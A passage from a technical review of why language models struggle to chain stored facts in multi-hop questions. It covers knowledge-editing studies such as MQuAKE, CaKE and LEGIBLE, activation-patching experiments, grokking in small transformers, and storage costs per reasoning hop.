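Much of the evidence comes from knowledge editing, which changes one fact in a trained model while trying to leave the rest unchanged. An edit replaces the object of a triple, for example so that the model says the Russian figure skater Yulia Lipnitskaya is a citizen of Latvia. Some methods calculate a change to a few MLP weights, as Meng and colleagues did to make a model say the Space Needle is in Paris. Others fine-tune the model on sentences that state the new fact.

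The benchmark *MQuAKE* (2023) tests edited models with multi-hop questions. In tests that updated GPT-J with real-world changes, every editing method except fine-tuning installed the new facts almost perfectly, but accuracy on multi-hop questions fell well below that of the unedited model. Chain of thought recovered much of the lost accuracy, and making more edits at once increased the loss.

In *CaKE*, Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause by testing Llama 3 8B on questions about real facts. They could read the bridge at the final position in 68% of the questions the model answered correctly, but in only 18% of those where it knew both facts and never managed to use the second one in a combined question. They concluded that edited facts also fail to reach the place where the second hop happens, and added practice tasks to the training data. One task tells the model that Japan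 is coloured green, then asks for the capital of the green country. On one part of the benchmark, multi-hop accuracy reached 57%, compared with 28% for ordinary fine-tuning and 18% for Meng and colleagues' method.

That average combines questions of very different difficulty. After the edit about Lipnitskaya, a model might be asked for the official language of her country of citizenship. The edit doesn't contain the answer, Latvian, so the model must use Latvia as a bridge. But if an edit changes the last fact in a chain, the answer is the word the model was just trained to produce. Shi found that 241 of 300 two-hop test cases were of this easier type, and that ordinary fine-tuning got 81% to 89% of them right. On 213 questions where the new object was only a bridge, fine-tuning scored 30% and CaKE between 27% and 34%, depending on the model. CaKE's practice tasks seem to have helped models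 give the new answer, but not reason from it.

### The bridge still looks like the old entity

The errors on the harder questions suggest two ways that chaining fails. After an edit that made Portugal the birthplace of gelato, a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B still used the old bridge, Italy, and named Rome as the capital of the country where gelato originated. When asked for the official language of Lipnitskaya's country, it gave the new bridge, "Latvia", instead of the language.

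Shi first located the layers in which the second hop uses its bridge. Shi took a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of" followed by a person's name, and replaced the vector at the end of the phrase in one layer. The new vector was the one the same model computes at the country's name in a neutral sentence, "This is about Japan". In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, replacing the vector in a layer between 2 and 10 raised accuracy on the second hop from 6% to as much as 20%. Writing the country's name in the question gave 34%. Replacements in late layers did little, because the second hop had already started without the bridge.

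In a second test, Shi found where this computation ends. The model kept 99% of its correct answers when later positions could not attend to the bridge from layer 24 onwards. Shi calls the layers in between the "reading window". Even when Shi blocked attention to the position at the end of the phrase, starting in the early layers, the three models tested kept more than half of their correct answers, so they must have used other positions or shortcuts for those.

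Fine-tuning changed the bridge's vector very little inside this window. Shi measured the squared distance from the bridge's vector in the test question to the original model's vector for the new entity, divided by that second vector's squared length. At layer 24, fine-tuning raised this ratio from 0.70 to 0.79, which means the bridge's vector moved slightly further from the new entity. It was closer to the new entity than to the old one in only 38% of questions, up from 23% before fine-tuning.

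To test whether this causes the failures, Shi patched the vector for the new entity into the bridge position and changed nothing else. Versions of Qwen2.5 edited by various methods had scored 21% to 28% on a fill-in-the-blank version of the 213 questions. With the patch, they all scored about 54%. Patching in the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20%. The later layers could therefore complete many of these second hops once the bridge position held a suitable vector.

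The patched vector may contain more than the bridge's identity. Geva and colleagues found that early MLPs add many attributes of an entity to the vector at its name. By the middle layers, the vector for Japan could already include its capital and head of state, so the later layers would only have to select one. In that case, part of the second lookup would have happened when the model read "This is about Japan". This concern is weaker for replacements as early as layer 2, which also worked.

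### Training the bridge into a usable form

Shi's remedy, LEGIBLE, adds two terms to the usual loss:

total loss = language-modelling loss + w × (read loss + keep loss)

The language-modelling loss teaches the model to state the new fact in several wordings. The read loss changes the bridge. Let h(s) be the edited model's vector at the end of a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of s", and let e(o) be the original model's vector for the new object o in "This is about o". Both come from the layer where the reading window ends. Then

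read loss = ‖h(s) − e(o)‖² / ‖e(o)‖²

where the double bars stand for the length of a vector. This loss reaches zero when the description of the bridge produces the same vector as its name.

The keep loss protects other facts with the same relation. For three other people s′, it compares the edited model's vector h(s′) with the vector h₀(s′) from before the edit:

keep loss = average over s′ of ‖h(s′) − h₀(s′)‖² / ‖h₀(s′)‖²

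Without this term, the edit could make other people Latvian too. The weight w is 3, and training includes no multi-hop questions.

The table gives accuracy on the 213 harder questions. The AlphaEdit method writes facts into early MLP layers. The last row gives the unedited models' accuracy on the same questions about the original facts.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 30% | 30% | 30% |
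| CaKE | 27% | 34% | 31% |
| AlphaEdit | 53% | 46% | 48% |
| LEGIBLE | 71% | 62% | 63% |
| Original facts | 54% | 51% | 52% |

The form of the target matters more than the extra supervision. When Shi pulled the bridge towards the new object's output embedding instead of its input embedding and kept everything else the same, the three models scored 22% to 23% rather than 25% to 27%. Balesni and colleagues' two bridge losses had targets similar to the output embedding, which may be why they helped so little. On Balesni and colleagues' questions about fictional people and real entities, LEGIBLE raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 17% to 49%. The model answered 67% correctly when the question named the entity.

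These scores count an answer as correct even if the model also names the bridge or the old answer. A stricter rule lowers LEGIBLE's score on Qwen2.5 from 71% to 50%, still well above fine-tuning (15%) and the original facts (35%). The edits also disrupt other facts. With LEGIBLE, Qwen2.5 kept only 66% of the facts it could recall before the edits about other subjects of the same relation, which is better than fine-tuning's 42% but much worse than AlphaEdit's 98%.

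A model can use an edited fact more readily than one from pretraining. Shi's explanation is that many pretraining facts have the same defect. Shi used LEGIBLE to retrain Qwen2.5 on first-hop facts it already knew, then asked questions with second hops and wordings that the training had not covered. Accuracy rose from 75% to 89%, while ordinary fine-tuning on the same sentences lowered it to 57%. But retraining 120 facts of one relation did not help the model use other facts with that relation, so it had not learned a general way of forming bridges.

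*Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) reaches a related conclusion about looser inferences from known facts. It calls a fact active if it supports such inferences, and inert if a model can recall it but not use it this way. Whether a fact was linearly readable from the model before fine-tuning predicted generalisation better than whether the model could recall it.

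In all of Shi's experiments, the bridge is an entity the model already knew. The read loss depends on this because its target is the original model's vector for that entity. For an invented person such as Russ's spouse Hay, that vector would contain nothing about her birth in Showing. The target could instead come from a model that had learned about Hay, but Shi did not test this.

Some of the editing cases did change both facts, and LEGIBLE answered 85% to 89% of those. This is weak evidence of chaining, because Shi trained a separate small set of weights for each case and the answer was a word the model had just learned. The model could have repeated that word without chaining the facts.

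### Wrong form or wrong layer?

Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) come closer to the case of two new facts in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*. They drew facts from a biomedical and an academic database, and confirmed that six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters had already stored at most 6% of them. In one example, a model learns that embryos express the protein IGFBP3 and that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3. It is then asked which drug targets the proteins expressed in embryos. The bridge, IGFBP3, is a real protein, so its name may have appeared in the models' earlier training data.

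After learning 1,000 biomedical facts, the models recalled about 99% of them but correctly answered only 8% to 18% of the questions that combined them. They answered 5% to 8% of the combined questions on the academic facts. Some of these correct answers may be guesses among recently learned names. A familiar bridge entity is not enough to make two new facts combine reliably.

Dai and colleagues then used a version of back-patching, in which they copied the model's vector for the starting entity from one layer to another within the same question, trying every pair of layers. With the best pair for each question, accuracy on the biomedical facts rose to between 32% and 54%. Copying helped when it moved vectors from early or late layers into the middle ones. Dai and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning stores facts in places that suffice for direct recall but are outside the middle layers, which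 do multi-hop reasoning. Once the model can recall the single facts, the training loss is close to zero, so further training does little to move them.

Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the patching scores are an upper bound. Qwen2.5-3B has 36 layers, which gives patching 1,296 chances to produce the right answer. Patching in a vector from an unrelated question raised the model's accuracy from 11% to 18%, compared with 54% for the question's own vector, but this control had only one chance per layer. The three Qwen models also did poorly when they wrote out the steps, scoring 13% to 39%. They may therefore have had trouble recalling the facts outside the question format used in training, although answers in the wrong format also counted as errors.

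A fairer test is to move the facts between layers during training, so that no layers have to be chosen at test time. Dai and colleagues added a loss that pulls the starting entity's vector in a middle layer towards its vector in a later layer. This raised accuracy from 9.6% to 18.7% in Qwen2.5-3B, but by only about two percentage points in the two Llama models.

When Shi tried the same loss on edited facts, it did worse than ordinary fine-tuning, scoring 23% on Qwen2.5 and 11% on Llama 3. It also destroyed most of Llama 3's unrelated knowledge. Shi argues that the later vector has the wrong form, so moving it earlier doesn't help. This explanation fits the results with edited facts, but not the gains in Dai and colleagues' models. The two studies differ in how many facts the models learned at once and in whether the second fact was new, and either difference could matter.

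### Practice before the new fact arrives

A model may also need to learn how to use a kind of fact before it is trained on new facts of that kind. Feng and colleagues propose that this happens in pretraining, when a model that has stored a fact is then trained on one of its consequences. For example, a model might learn which city someone lives in, then be trained on text that gives the language that person speaks. It can memorise the language, or it can learn to retrieve the city from its weights and infer the language from that. If the consequence comes first, the model can only memorise it, because it has no stored city to retrieve.

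Feng and colleagues tested this prediction with invented relations. In their data, "John Doe dax Tokyo" implies "John Doe wug the tiger", because each of 20 cities has its own animal. They trained OLMo 7B on both kinds of statement about 80 people, in different orders, then taught it the "dax" facts for 20 new people and tested whether it could work out their animals. It did much better if the first stage had presented the facts before their consequences, or mixed the two together, than if all the consequences had come first, even though it had learned all the training statements in every case.

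In a second test, they took the weight change from training on the consequences after the facts and added it to a copy of the model that had learned different cities for the same 80 people. The average rank of the correct animal under the new cities improved from 9.1 to 1.1, where 0 is best. Adding the weight change from a model trained only on the consequences gave an average rank of 8.4. The transferred weights therefore seem to contain a procedure for getting from a stored city to its animal. They also contained some memorised answers, since the animals for the old cities moved up in rank too.

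The order effect was weaker in Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2, and in some settings training on the consequences first worked about as well. Feng and colleagues infer that models can also learn this ability in another way, which they have not identified. The people in the final test were new, but all the cities had appeared in the earlier training, so the model had already been trained to get from each city to its animal.

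Karmim and colleagues withheld this kind of practice for some of the people in their data. They built on *Physics of Language Models* (2023), which found a similar failure with single facts. A model could memorise the biographies of 100,000 invented people and still answer almost no questions about the people left out of its question-answering training. Varying the biographies in pretraining fixed this, so Karmim and colleagues varied theirs too. They then divided the people into two groups. Pretraining included statements that combined two facts about the first group, such as when someone's closest friend was born, but only single facts about the second.

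They tried nine formats for the extra training data, using sentences, bare triples or both, with and without the name of the bridge. With the best format, GPT-2 correctly answered 76% of two-hop questions about people in the first group who did not appear in fine-tuning. With every format, it got only 1% to 2% right for the second group. The contrast was clearest in a Llama-style model, which, with one format, recalled 98% to 99% of the single facts about both groups but correctly answered 77% of two-hop questions about the first and 1% about the second.

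Even the first group improved only with formats that left out the bridge, not with those that always named it. Pretraining had already combined facts about these people, so the successes may partly reflect memorised combinations. Karmim and colleagues suspect that the models learned associations tied to particular people. Three-hop accuracy was about 1% to 2% throughout.

### Practice matters most for the second fact

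The people in Karmim and colleagues' second group had no practice with either hop. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* separates the two. Its authors trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on 40,000 facts about 2,000 abstract entities, along with 273,600 two-hop questions. The questions used only 95% of the facts. The model saw the remaining 5% only as single facts, called "unpractised" here:

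| First fact | Second fact | Standard model | Looped model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | 100% | 100% |
| Unpractised | Practised | partial success, late in training | 97% |
| Practised | Unpractised | near chance | 97% |
| Unpractised | Unpractised | near chance | 84% |

The standard model could learn to use an unpractised fact as the first hop, but never as the second. It had represented the bridge correctly by layer 5, but learning single facts had not trained the upper layers to retrieve anything from such a representation. This is because when the model answers a one-hop question, the lower layers find the object and the upper layers only have to convert it into an output.

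To test this account, the researchers continued training the upper layers on the unpractised facts, but supplied the subject and relation as internal vectors instead of words. Accuracy on the failed questions rose substantially, although the extra training included no two-hop questions. The looped model removes the problem by sending its vectors through the same four layers twice, so the layers that retrieve a fact from an entity's name can also retrieve it from the bridge.

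In the standard model, the bridge's vector had a cosine similarity of −0.003 to the vector that the first layer computes from the entity's name, where 1 means identical directions. In the looped model, the similarity was 0.81. These measurements from trained models correspond to the unrelated and matching codes in the lookup-table account. The looped design also worked on real facts in natural language, though accuracy with two unpractised facts was lower, at 62% to 66%.

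### Which explanations can be true together?

Shi argues that a fine-tuned model's reasoning is intact and only the bridge is wrong. In the small transformers, the bridge is correct but the upper layers can't use it. These findings can both be true because the models were trained differently on the second fact. Pretraining text probably gives a model many chances to retrieve Japan's head of state after an indirect reference to Japan. The small transformer was not trained this way on the facts it failed on. Chaining would then require both a bridge in a usable form and later layers that can retrieve the second fact from it.

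This would also explain most of Balesni and colleagues' results. Fictional people could sometimes be linked to real entities because the second fact came from pretraining. With an invented spouse and an invented birthplace, both requirements could fail. Karmim and colleagues' result can't mean that a person must always have appeared in combined statements, since Balesni and colleagues' fictional people had not and could still sometimes be linked.

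One result from Feng and colleagues doesn't fit. OLMo could use the newly learned name of a city's mayor as the second hop, although it had never practised using that fact this way. Practice with facts about other mayors may have taught it to do this, though the small transformer failed despite practising many facts with the same relations. OLMo's test was easier, since the right name only had to rank highly among 20. OLMo's much larger pretraining may also have taught it to store new facts in more than one place.

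A useful experiment would teach a pretrained model that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in Showing, along with many similar pairs. It would add the read loss for some pairs, with the target taken from a model that has already learned about Hay. For some pairs it would also provide practice through another person. The model could learn that Hay is Ann's boss and train on the question of where Ann's boss was born, while the test still asks about Russ. The explanations predict different results:

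| | No practice | Practice through Ann |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Fails, as in earlier experiments | Works if practice was missing |
| With the read loss | Works if only the bridge's form was wrong | Works if the two requirements are enough |

If practice worked without the read loss, researchers would still need to check whether it had changed the form of the bridge. A further condition could replace the read loss with Dai and colleagues' loss. If that worked equally well, the layer would matter more than the form. The test would also have to rule out guessing, because practice makes "Showing" a more common answer. Researchers could do this by comparing "Showing" with the birthplaces of other people's bosses, which the model had practised equally often.

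## Can a transformer trained from scratch learn to chain facts?

A standard transformer can learn to chain facts, but with ordinary training data it can chain only facts that it has already practised combining with others. Wang, Yue and colleagues showed this in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024). They trained their networks only on made-up facts, so they knew exactly which facts a network had seen together. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* later adapted their experimental design.

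### Generalising long after memorising

The main dataset has 2,000 entities and 200 relations. Each entity is the subject of 20 facts with randomly chosen relations and objects, which makes 40,000 facts. Every entity and relation is a single meaningless token, so the network can't guess an answer from a name. With real names in place of these tokens, a two-hop question would be "Imagine, performer, spouse", and the network would have to predict "Yoko Ono" as the next token.

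The training data stated every fact singly, but its two-hop questions left out 5% of them. This allowed two kinds of test:

- In-distribution composition uses new combinations of practised facts, meaning facts that appeared in other training combinations. For example, training might ask where the performer of "Imagine" was born and who married Sean Lennon's father. The test then asks who married the performer of "Imagine".
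- Out-of-distribution composition uses combinations of the 2,000 unpractised facts.

In one run, a GPT-2-style transformer with eight layers was trained on data that included 273,600 two-hop questions. After about 14,000 steps, it got more than 99% of its training data right, but its accuracy on new in-distribution questions had never exceeded 9.2%. That accuracy kept rising and was almost perfect after about 50 times as many steps. Power and colleagues first described this delayed generalisation, known as grokking, in 2022, in small networks that learned algorithmic tasks.

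Each step used 512 examples, so the network had gone through its training data about 23 times by the time it fitted that data, and more than 1,000 times by the time it had nearly mastered the new combinations. Its accuracy on out-of-distribution composition was still zero after 2 million steps.

### The ratio of combined questions to single facts

The length of the delay depended strongly on one ratio:

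φ = two-hop questions in training / practised facts

In the run above, φ was 7.2. With φ at 18, the network reached 96.7% on new combinations before it had finished fitting its training data, so the delay disappeared.

Wang and colleagues then kept φ at 9 and varied the number of entities, which also changed the amount of data. The delay hardly changed when measured in passes through the data. These results suggest that the mix of data matters more than the amount, whereas earlier explanations of grokking assumed that a network needs some critical amount. Larger networks needed fewer steps but otherwise behaved the same way.

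Every two-hop question uses one fact as its first hop and another as its second, so the ratio φ is also the average number of questions in which a practised fact plays each role. A higher φ also leaves fewer combinations for the test. A practised fact can lead on to about 19 others, so training covers about 38% of the possible combinations at φ = 7.2 and about 95% at φ = 18. Because every entity had 20 facts in all of these experiments, they can't separate the benefit of more practice per fact from the benefit of having fewer combinations left out of training.

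*Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) directly measures the evidence for each new combination. Suppose a network is trained on two questions, where the performer of "Imagine" was born and where Sean Lennon's father was born, and the answer to both is Liverpool. This is one piece of evidence that the two descriptions are interchangeable. If the network also learns who married Sean Lennon's father, it can give the same answer for the performer of "Imagine". In the experiments, networks learned new combinations sooner when more matching answers of this kind supported them, and accuracy stayed at chance when there were none.

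They also proved how much data a learner needs if it relies only on such evidence. Suppose a two-hop task has n possible tokens, and the learner treats two descriptions as interchangeable after k shared questions. The number of training examples it needs then grows roughly as

n^(2.5 − 0.5/k)

The number of examples required grows as n raised to a power between 2 and 2.5. Chang and colleagues measured an exponent of 2.26 in GPT-2, and it stayed about the same from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The number of underlying facts in their task grows as n², so doubling n gives four times as many facts but requires about 4.8 times as many examples. The required ratio of examples to facts therefore rises by a fifth. This qualifies the claim that only the ratio matters, although the two tasks differ. Wang and colleagues gave each entity 20 facts regardless of the number of entities, while the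 number of facts per entity in Chang and colleagues' task grows with n.

Evidence of this kind helps only if the second step depends on just the bridge and the second relation. "How old was the performer of Imagine when it came out?" uses the song twice, once to find Lennon and once to find the date, so "Sean Lennon's father" can't replace "the performer of Imagine". On a task where both steps used the same input, Chang and colleagues' network needed almost every possible example and 36,000 passes through the data to reach 96%. Even then, it represented the bridge differently in each context.

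### Why chaining displaces memorised answers

A network that already answers every training question correctly might seem to have no reason to change. Wang and colleagues explain the change by comparing how much each solution has to store. For F practised facts,

memorising: F + φF entries

chaining: at most 2F entries

A network that memorises needs an entry for each fact and each two-hop question. A network that chains facts needs only an entry for each fact, plus a second copy of the facts used as second hops. Counting the unpractised facts, memorising takes about 314,000 entries in the run with φ = 7.2, while chaining takes at most 78,000.

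Memorising comes first because it quickly fits the training data. Wang and colleagues argue that two things then favour chaining, the smaller solution: gradient descent's tendency to find simple solutions, and weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks all weights slightly at every step. A larger φ makes chaining smaller relative to memorising, which would explain why it shortens the delay. Doubling the number of facts at the same φ doubles both totals, so it gives chaining no further advantage.

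If this explanation is right, stronger weight decay should shorten the delay, and it did. This is good evidence for the explanation but doesn't prove it, because weight decay penalises the size of the weights, which the number of entries only roughly indicates.

### The circuit, layer by layer

To see how the network chains facts, Wang and colleagues changed one token of a question, such as the first relation, and recorded the resulting internal vectors. They then patched these vectors one at a time into the original run and counted how often the answer changed. Together with the logit lens, this revealed a simple circuit in the eight-layer network:

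1. In layers 1 to 5, at the position of "performer", the network retrieves John Lennon.
2. In the same layers, at the position of "spouse", it keeps hold of the second relation. The vector there doesn't yet depend on the song or on "performer".
3. In layers 6 to 8, at the position of "spouse", it combines Lennon with "spouse" and retrieves Yoko Ono.

The bridge was readable in layer 5 even before grokking began, but replacing its vector barely affected the answer. The effect grew as the network learned to generalise. This suggests that the network could already do the first hop before grokking and learned the second hop during it.

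The bridge appears so early because attention at each token covers only that token and earlier ones. At "performer", the network therefore computes the same vector for the two-hop question as for the single fact "Imagine, performer", and learning the single fact already requires that vector to lead to Lennon.

The circuit also explains why out-of-distribution composition fails. The second hop takes place in the upper layers, so the network needs a copy of the second fact there. Training on two-hop questions creates such copies, but only for the facts that those questions use as second hops. The network can answer a single-fact question about any of the other 2,000 facts from its lower layers, so nothing in training pushes it to store them again higher up. Wang and colleagues checked that layer 5 held the right bridge and the right second relation for these questions too. The upper layers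 had the right input but no entry for it. (A network that uses the same weights in its lower and upper layers needs only one copy, and it did eventually learn to answer such questions.)

### Comparing two facts is easier than chaining them

Wang and colleagues also trained networks to compare facts, using a dataset of 1,000 entities with 20 attributes each. For example, a network might learn the ages of Ann and Bob as single facts and then have to classify Ann as younger than Bob, older, or the same age. The networks again generalised only after a long delay, but this time they also succeeded with facts that had not appeared in any training comparison.

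Comparing two people's ages differs from chaining facts because neither retrieval depends on the other. The lower layers retrieve Ann's age at the position of her name and Bob's age at his, and the upper layers only compare the two values. The network needs only one copy of each fact, and a fact that appeared only on its own in training is already stored in the lower layers, where retrieval happens. Frontier models show a similar contrast. Claude Opus 4.5 could usually add two retrieved numbers but could rarely use the sum to retrieve another fact.

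A harder version of the task left out some entities' values and gave only comparisons involving those entities. The network correctly compared pairs of entities 99.3% of the time without being told either value. It had worked out most of the missing values from the comparisons. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, leading models in 2024, scored at most 37% with the relevant facts in their prompts, compared with 33% for guessing. Facts in the prompt are therefore not always easier to combine than facts in the weights, at least when a model has to search through thousands of them.

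### The second hop is the obstacle

Wang and colleagues' out-of-distribution questions used unpractised facts for both hops. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, tested each hop separately on a dataset of the same size. Their network first memorised its training data and then learned in-distribution composition. In a third, slower phase, it learned to use unpractised facts as first hops, but it never learned to use them as second hops. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* later confirmed this asymmetry.

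To find out what second hops require, Ye and colleagues removed every training question that used certain facts as the second hop, while keeping questions that used the same facts as the first. The network then failed on exactly the test questions that needed those facts as second hops. Frequency mattered as well. The more training questions used a fact as a second hop, the earlier the network could answer new ones that did. In chains of three facts, an unpractised fact again worked only in first place. (Longer chains also need far more training data, as Yao, Du and colleagues found in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025).)

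An unpractised fact is more likely to work as the first hop than as the second, because single facts and two-hop questions share the same opening tokens. If (Imagine, performer, John Lennon) is unpractised, the network still learns to produce a vector for Lennon at "performer". With enough training, that vector becomes similar to the ones it produces for Lennon in practised questions, and the upper layers can then use it. This worked when 80% of the facts were practised, but not when only 50% or 30% were.

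Training on single facts was not essential. A network that Ye and colleagues trained only on two-hop questions still learned in-distribution composition, though much later. Its training data never named the performer of "Imagine", so it must have learned from the answers which descriptions refer to the same person. Chang and colleagues' networks were also trained without single facts, so they learned in the same way.

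Ye and colleagues also found that a readable bridge is a poor indicator of whether a network can chain facts. With the logit lens, they could read the bridge from layer 5 for 92% of practised facts during the first phase, when the network was still memorising. Success at chaining depended on whether different descriptions of the same entity produced similar vectors.

Another experiment left out the standalone statements of all practised facts. Early in training, the network could still name the objects of some of those facts. It later lost this ability while its two-hop answers kept improving, apparently because it had switched to an internal representation that its output layer couldn't decode.

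### Is grokking necessary?

Grokking and chaining appeared together in these experiments, but He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* that each can occur without the other. All their networks reuse the same weights in several layers, which makes out-of-distribution composition possible.

With ordinary training data, such a network fitted the data after about 100,000 steps. Over the next 200,000 steps, the correct bridge became readable on out-of-distribution questions, but the answers became reliable only after about a million steps. He and colleagues then added training questions that paired each unpractised fact with practised ones, in both roles. Within 300,000 steps, the bridge was readable in the middle layers whenever the network answered a test question correctly, as it was in the network trained on ordinary data. They conclude that grokking gradually brings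 the other facts into the circuit the network has already formed for practised facts, rather than creating a new way of reasoning.

In another run, He and colleagues added only the questions that used these facts as second hops. Accuracy again rose late, as in grokking, but the middle layers had no readable bridge when the model answered correctly. They call this fake grokking. The missing bridge would be weak evidence on its own, because the logit lens can miss a bridge that the network is using.

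A transfer test supports their interpretation. He and colleagues fine-tuned their networks on 2,000 new facts about familiar entities, 8,000 old facts, and two-hop questions about the old facts. Networks with the circuit could use a new fact as a first hop almost immediately. The network without a readable bridge memorised the new facts but didn't learn to combine them with old ones.

Even the circuit helped with only the first hop. When a new fact came second, the networks found the right bridge but not the answer. To get the answer, they needed either another long period of training or many more examples combining the new facts. This is surprising for networks that share weights between layers, which should need only one copy of each fact. The looped network in the previous section could use unpractised facts as second hops, but it had learned those facts along with everything else. Adding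 facts later seems to be harder, even for a network that has already learned to chain.

### Can different training data remove the limit?

Wang and colleagues attributed the out-of-distribution failure to the transformer's design, which doesn't let layers share what they store. Venuto and Venuto (2026) showed in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* that a standard transformer can overcome this failure if the same facts appear in training in a second format. They used a smaller dataset with 200 entities, 20 relations and a φ of 12.6.

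The training data stated each fact both in the usual form, "John Lennon, spouse", and with a meaningless placeholder in front. The placeholder moves Lennon's name to the second position, where the network holds the bridge (the answer to the first hop) in a two-hop question, and moves "spouse" to the third. The training data still contained no two-hop questions about the out-of-distribution facts, but accuracy on composing them, which stayed near zero with ordinary data, eventually reached 100%.

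The network failed when only the unpractised facts appeared in the new format. It also needed to see the practised facts in that format, probably because they connect the format to the two-hop questions. When some of the unpractised facts were missing from the new format, the network only partly succeeded. Without any two-hop questions in training, it didn't learn to chain at all.

Venuto and Venuto measured only accuracy, so their results don't show whether the upper layers had acquired the missing copies. On a dataset as large as Wang and colleagues', accuracy was still rising but below 100% when training ended. But the smaller experiment shows that a standard transformer's design doesn't rule out this kind of generalisation.

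### Real facts

In *Grokking in the Wild*, Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci (2025) tried to produce grokking with facts from Wikipedia. They started from 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of multi-hop questions with about one combined question for every two single facts (φ ≈ 0.5). By Wang and colleagues' count, chaining saves little or nothing at that ratio, so Abramov and colleagues had a language model generate more facts and questions, some of them false. For questions that chain facts, they expanded 200 single facts and 100 combined questions to 800 and 5,000, which raised φ to 6.25. For comparison questions, such as whether two places are in the same country, they raised φ to 8.

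They then trained a GPT-2-style network with eight layers from scratch. The table shows its accuracy on facts in the form of short triples:

| | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution | Out-of-distribution, without added data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 100% | 96% | 59% |
| Chaining | 93% | 7% | 3% |

Abramov and colleagues report up to 95–100% accuracy on the benchmark, but only on comparisons. On chains, the network failed with facts it had seen only on their own, as Wang and colleagues' networks had, though the added data helped with new combinations of practised facts. When the facts came in full paragraphs instead of triples, the network learned more slowly, and even on comparisons it generalised much less well to unpractised facts.

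### How far do these results apply to large models?

This account fits Yang and colleagues' finding of stronger evidence for the first hop than for the second in Llama 2. Wang and colleagues suggest that missing copies in the upper layers may be the reason. The account also fits Yang and colleagues' suggestion that models chain facts more easily through countries than through years because pretraining gives them more practice with countries.

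Recent frontier models can answer questions that combine facts in unusual ways, such as which chemical element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. This may be consistent with the small experiments, because a network needs practice with each fact but not with each combination. If pretraining often required a model to get from an indirectly described number to the element with that atomic number, the Tesla question is in-distribution composition, which small transformers can also learn. Nobody can check this without access to the training data.

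Facts added by fine-tuning give a cleaner comparison, and the evidence from them is mixed. Dai and colleagues' models could rarely combine two new facts, as expected from the small experiments. But OLMo 7B, which seems to store new facts at several depths, could use a newly learned fact about a mayor as the second hop, so results from an eight-layer network may overstate how often models lack the second copy. Size alone doesn't seem to be enough, though. Karmim and colleagues found that GPT-2 models with 124 million, 354 million and 774 million parameters failed equally badly on people whose facts had never been combined in pretraining.

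Real names usually consist of several tokens and share some of them with other names. When Wang and colleagues gave each entity a first and a last name, with up to 40 entities sharing each, the network still generalised but took longer. A greater difference from real data is that their facts were random. Real facts follow patterns that a model could use to guess an answer or to organise what it stores. The same real fact can also be the first hop in one text and the second hop in another.

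It is also unclear whether large models go through anything like grokking, since they see most of their training text only about once. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for it in ten snapshots of the 7-billion-parameter model OLMoE, taken at regular intervals during pretraining. The model memorised different groups of texts at different times, and its scores on related test questions rose only later. There was no single moment when it began to generalise. Each group's rise looks sudden partly because Li and colleagues grouped the test questions by when the model started to answer them consistently. They tested mathematics, code and general question answering, and did not isolate the chaining of stored facts.

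The ratio of combined statements to single facts in pretraining text is also unknown. Ye and colleagues think it is high because most entities appear in richly connected contexts, but they offer this only as a plausible assumption. The ratio was about 0.5 in 2WikiMultiHopQA, though that reflects how the dataset's creators wrote questions more than how people usually write. It probably also varies greatly between kinds of fact. If so, a large model could be well past grokking for facts about countries but still rely on memorised answers for facts about years.

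## What does each extra hop cost in data, layers and storage?

Suppose a model has to know about 1,000 entities, each with 10 relations to other entities. There are then 10,000 single facts, 100,000 two-hop answers and a million three-hop answers. It takes about 10 bits to pick out one entity from 1,000, so the storage a model needs, in millions of bits, depends on how it answers:

| | One hop | Two hops | Three hops |
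|---|---|---|---|
| A flat table with an entry for every answer | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| A copy of the facts for each hop | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| One copy that every hop uses | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

For N entities, R relations and k hops, the three methods need N × Rᵏ, k × N × R and N × R entries. One copy is enough for a model that writes out its steps. In a single forward pass, a standard transformer can't return to an earlier layer, so it needs a copy for each hop. (It could also move the burden into its embeddings, but Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, show that these would then have to grow exponentially with the number of hops.)

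The gap widens quickly in a larger world. With a million entities and 100 relations, storing every single fact takes 2 billion bits, every two-hop answer 200 billion, and every three-hop answer 20 trillion. In the 2024 part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li found that GPT-2 models can store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter if they see each fact 1,000 times in training. At that rate, a model would need 2 billion parameters to store two copies of the facts, but 100 billion to memorise every two-hop answer and 10 trillion for every three-hop answer. A model can memorise the combinations people often mention, but not every possible combination.

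### Does a model store each fact twice?

These counts could help us infer how a model answers two-hop questions without looking inside it. In the world of 1,000 entities, a model that stores 2 bits per parameter needs about 50,000 parameters for one copy of the facts, 100,000 for two copies and 500,000 for a flat table of two-hop answers. If models start to answer every question correctly at around 100,000 parameters, they can't be memorising the answers, and they probably store the facts twice.

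Johnston, Sanz and Belrose used this reasoning in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*. They invented between 1,000 and 250,000 people, each with 17 random relations to other people and four other properties, such as a birth city. They then trained small transformers, with 250,000 to 15 million parameters, on questions like "Who is Bob's mother's boss?" The training data stated every fact in a one-hop question and contained ten two-hop questions for every one-hop question. To estimate how much a model had stored, they used

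stored information = information in the dataset − the model's remaining loss

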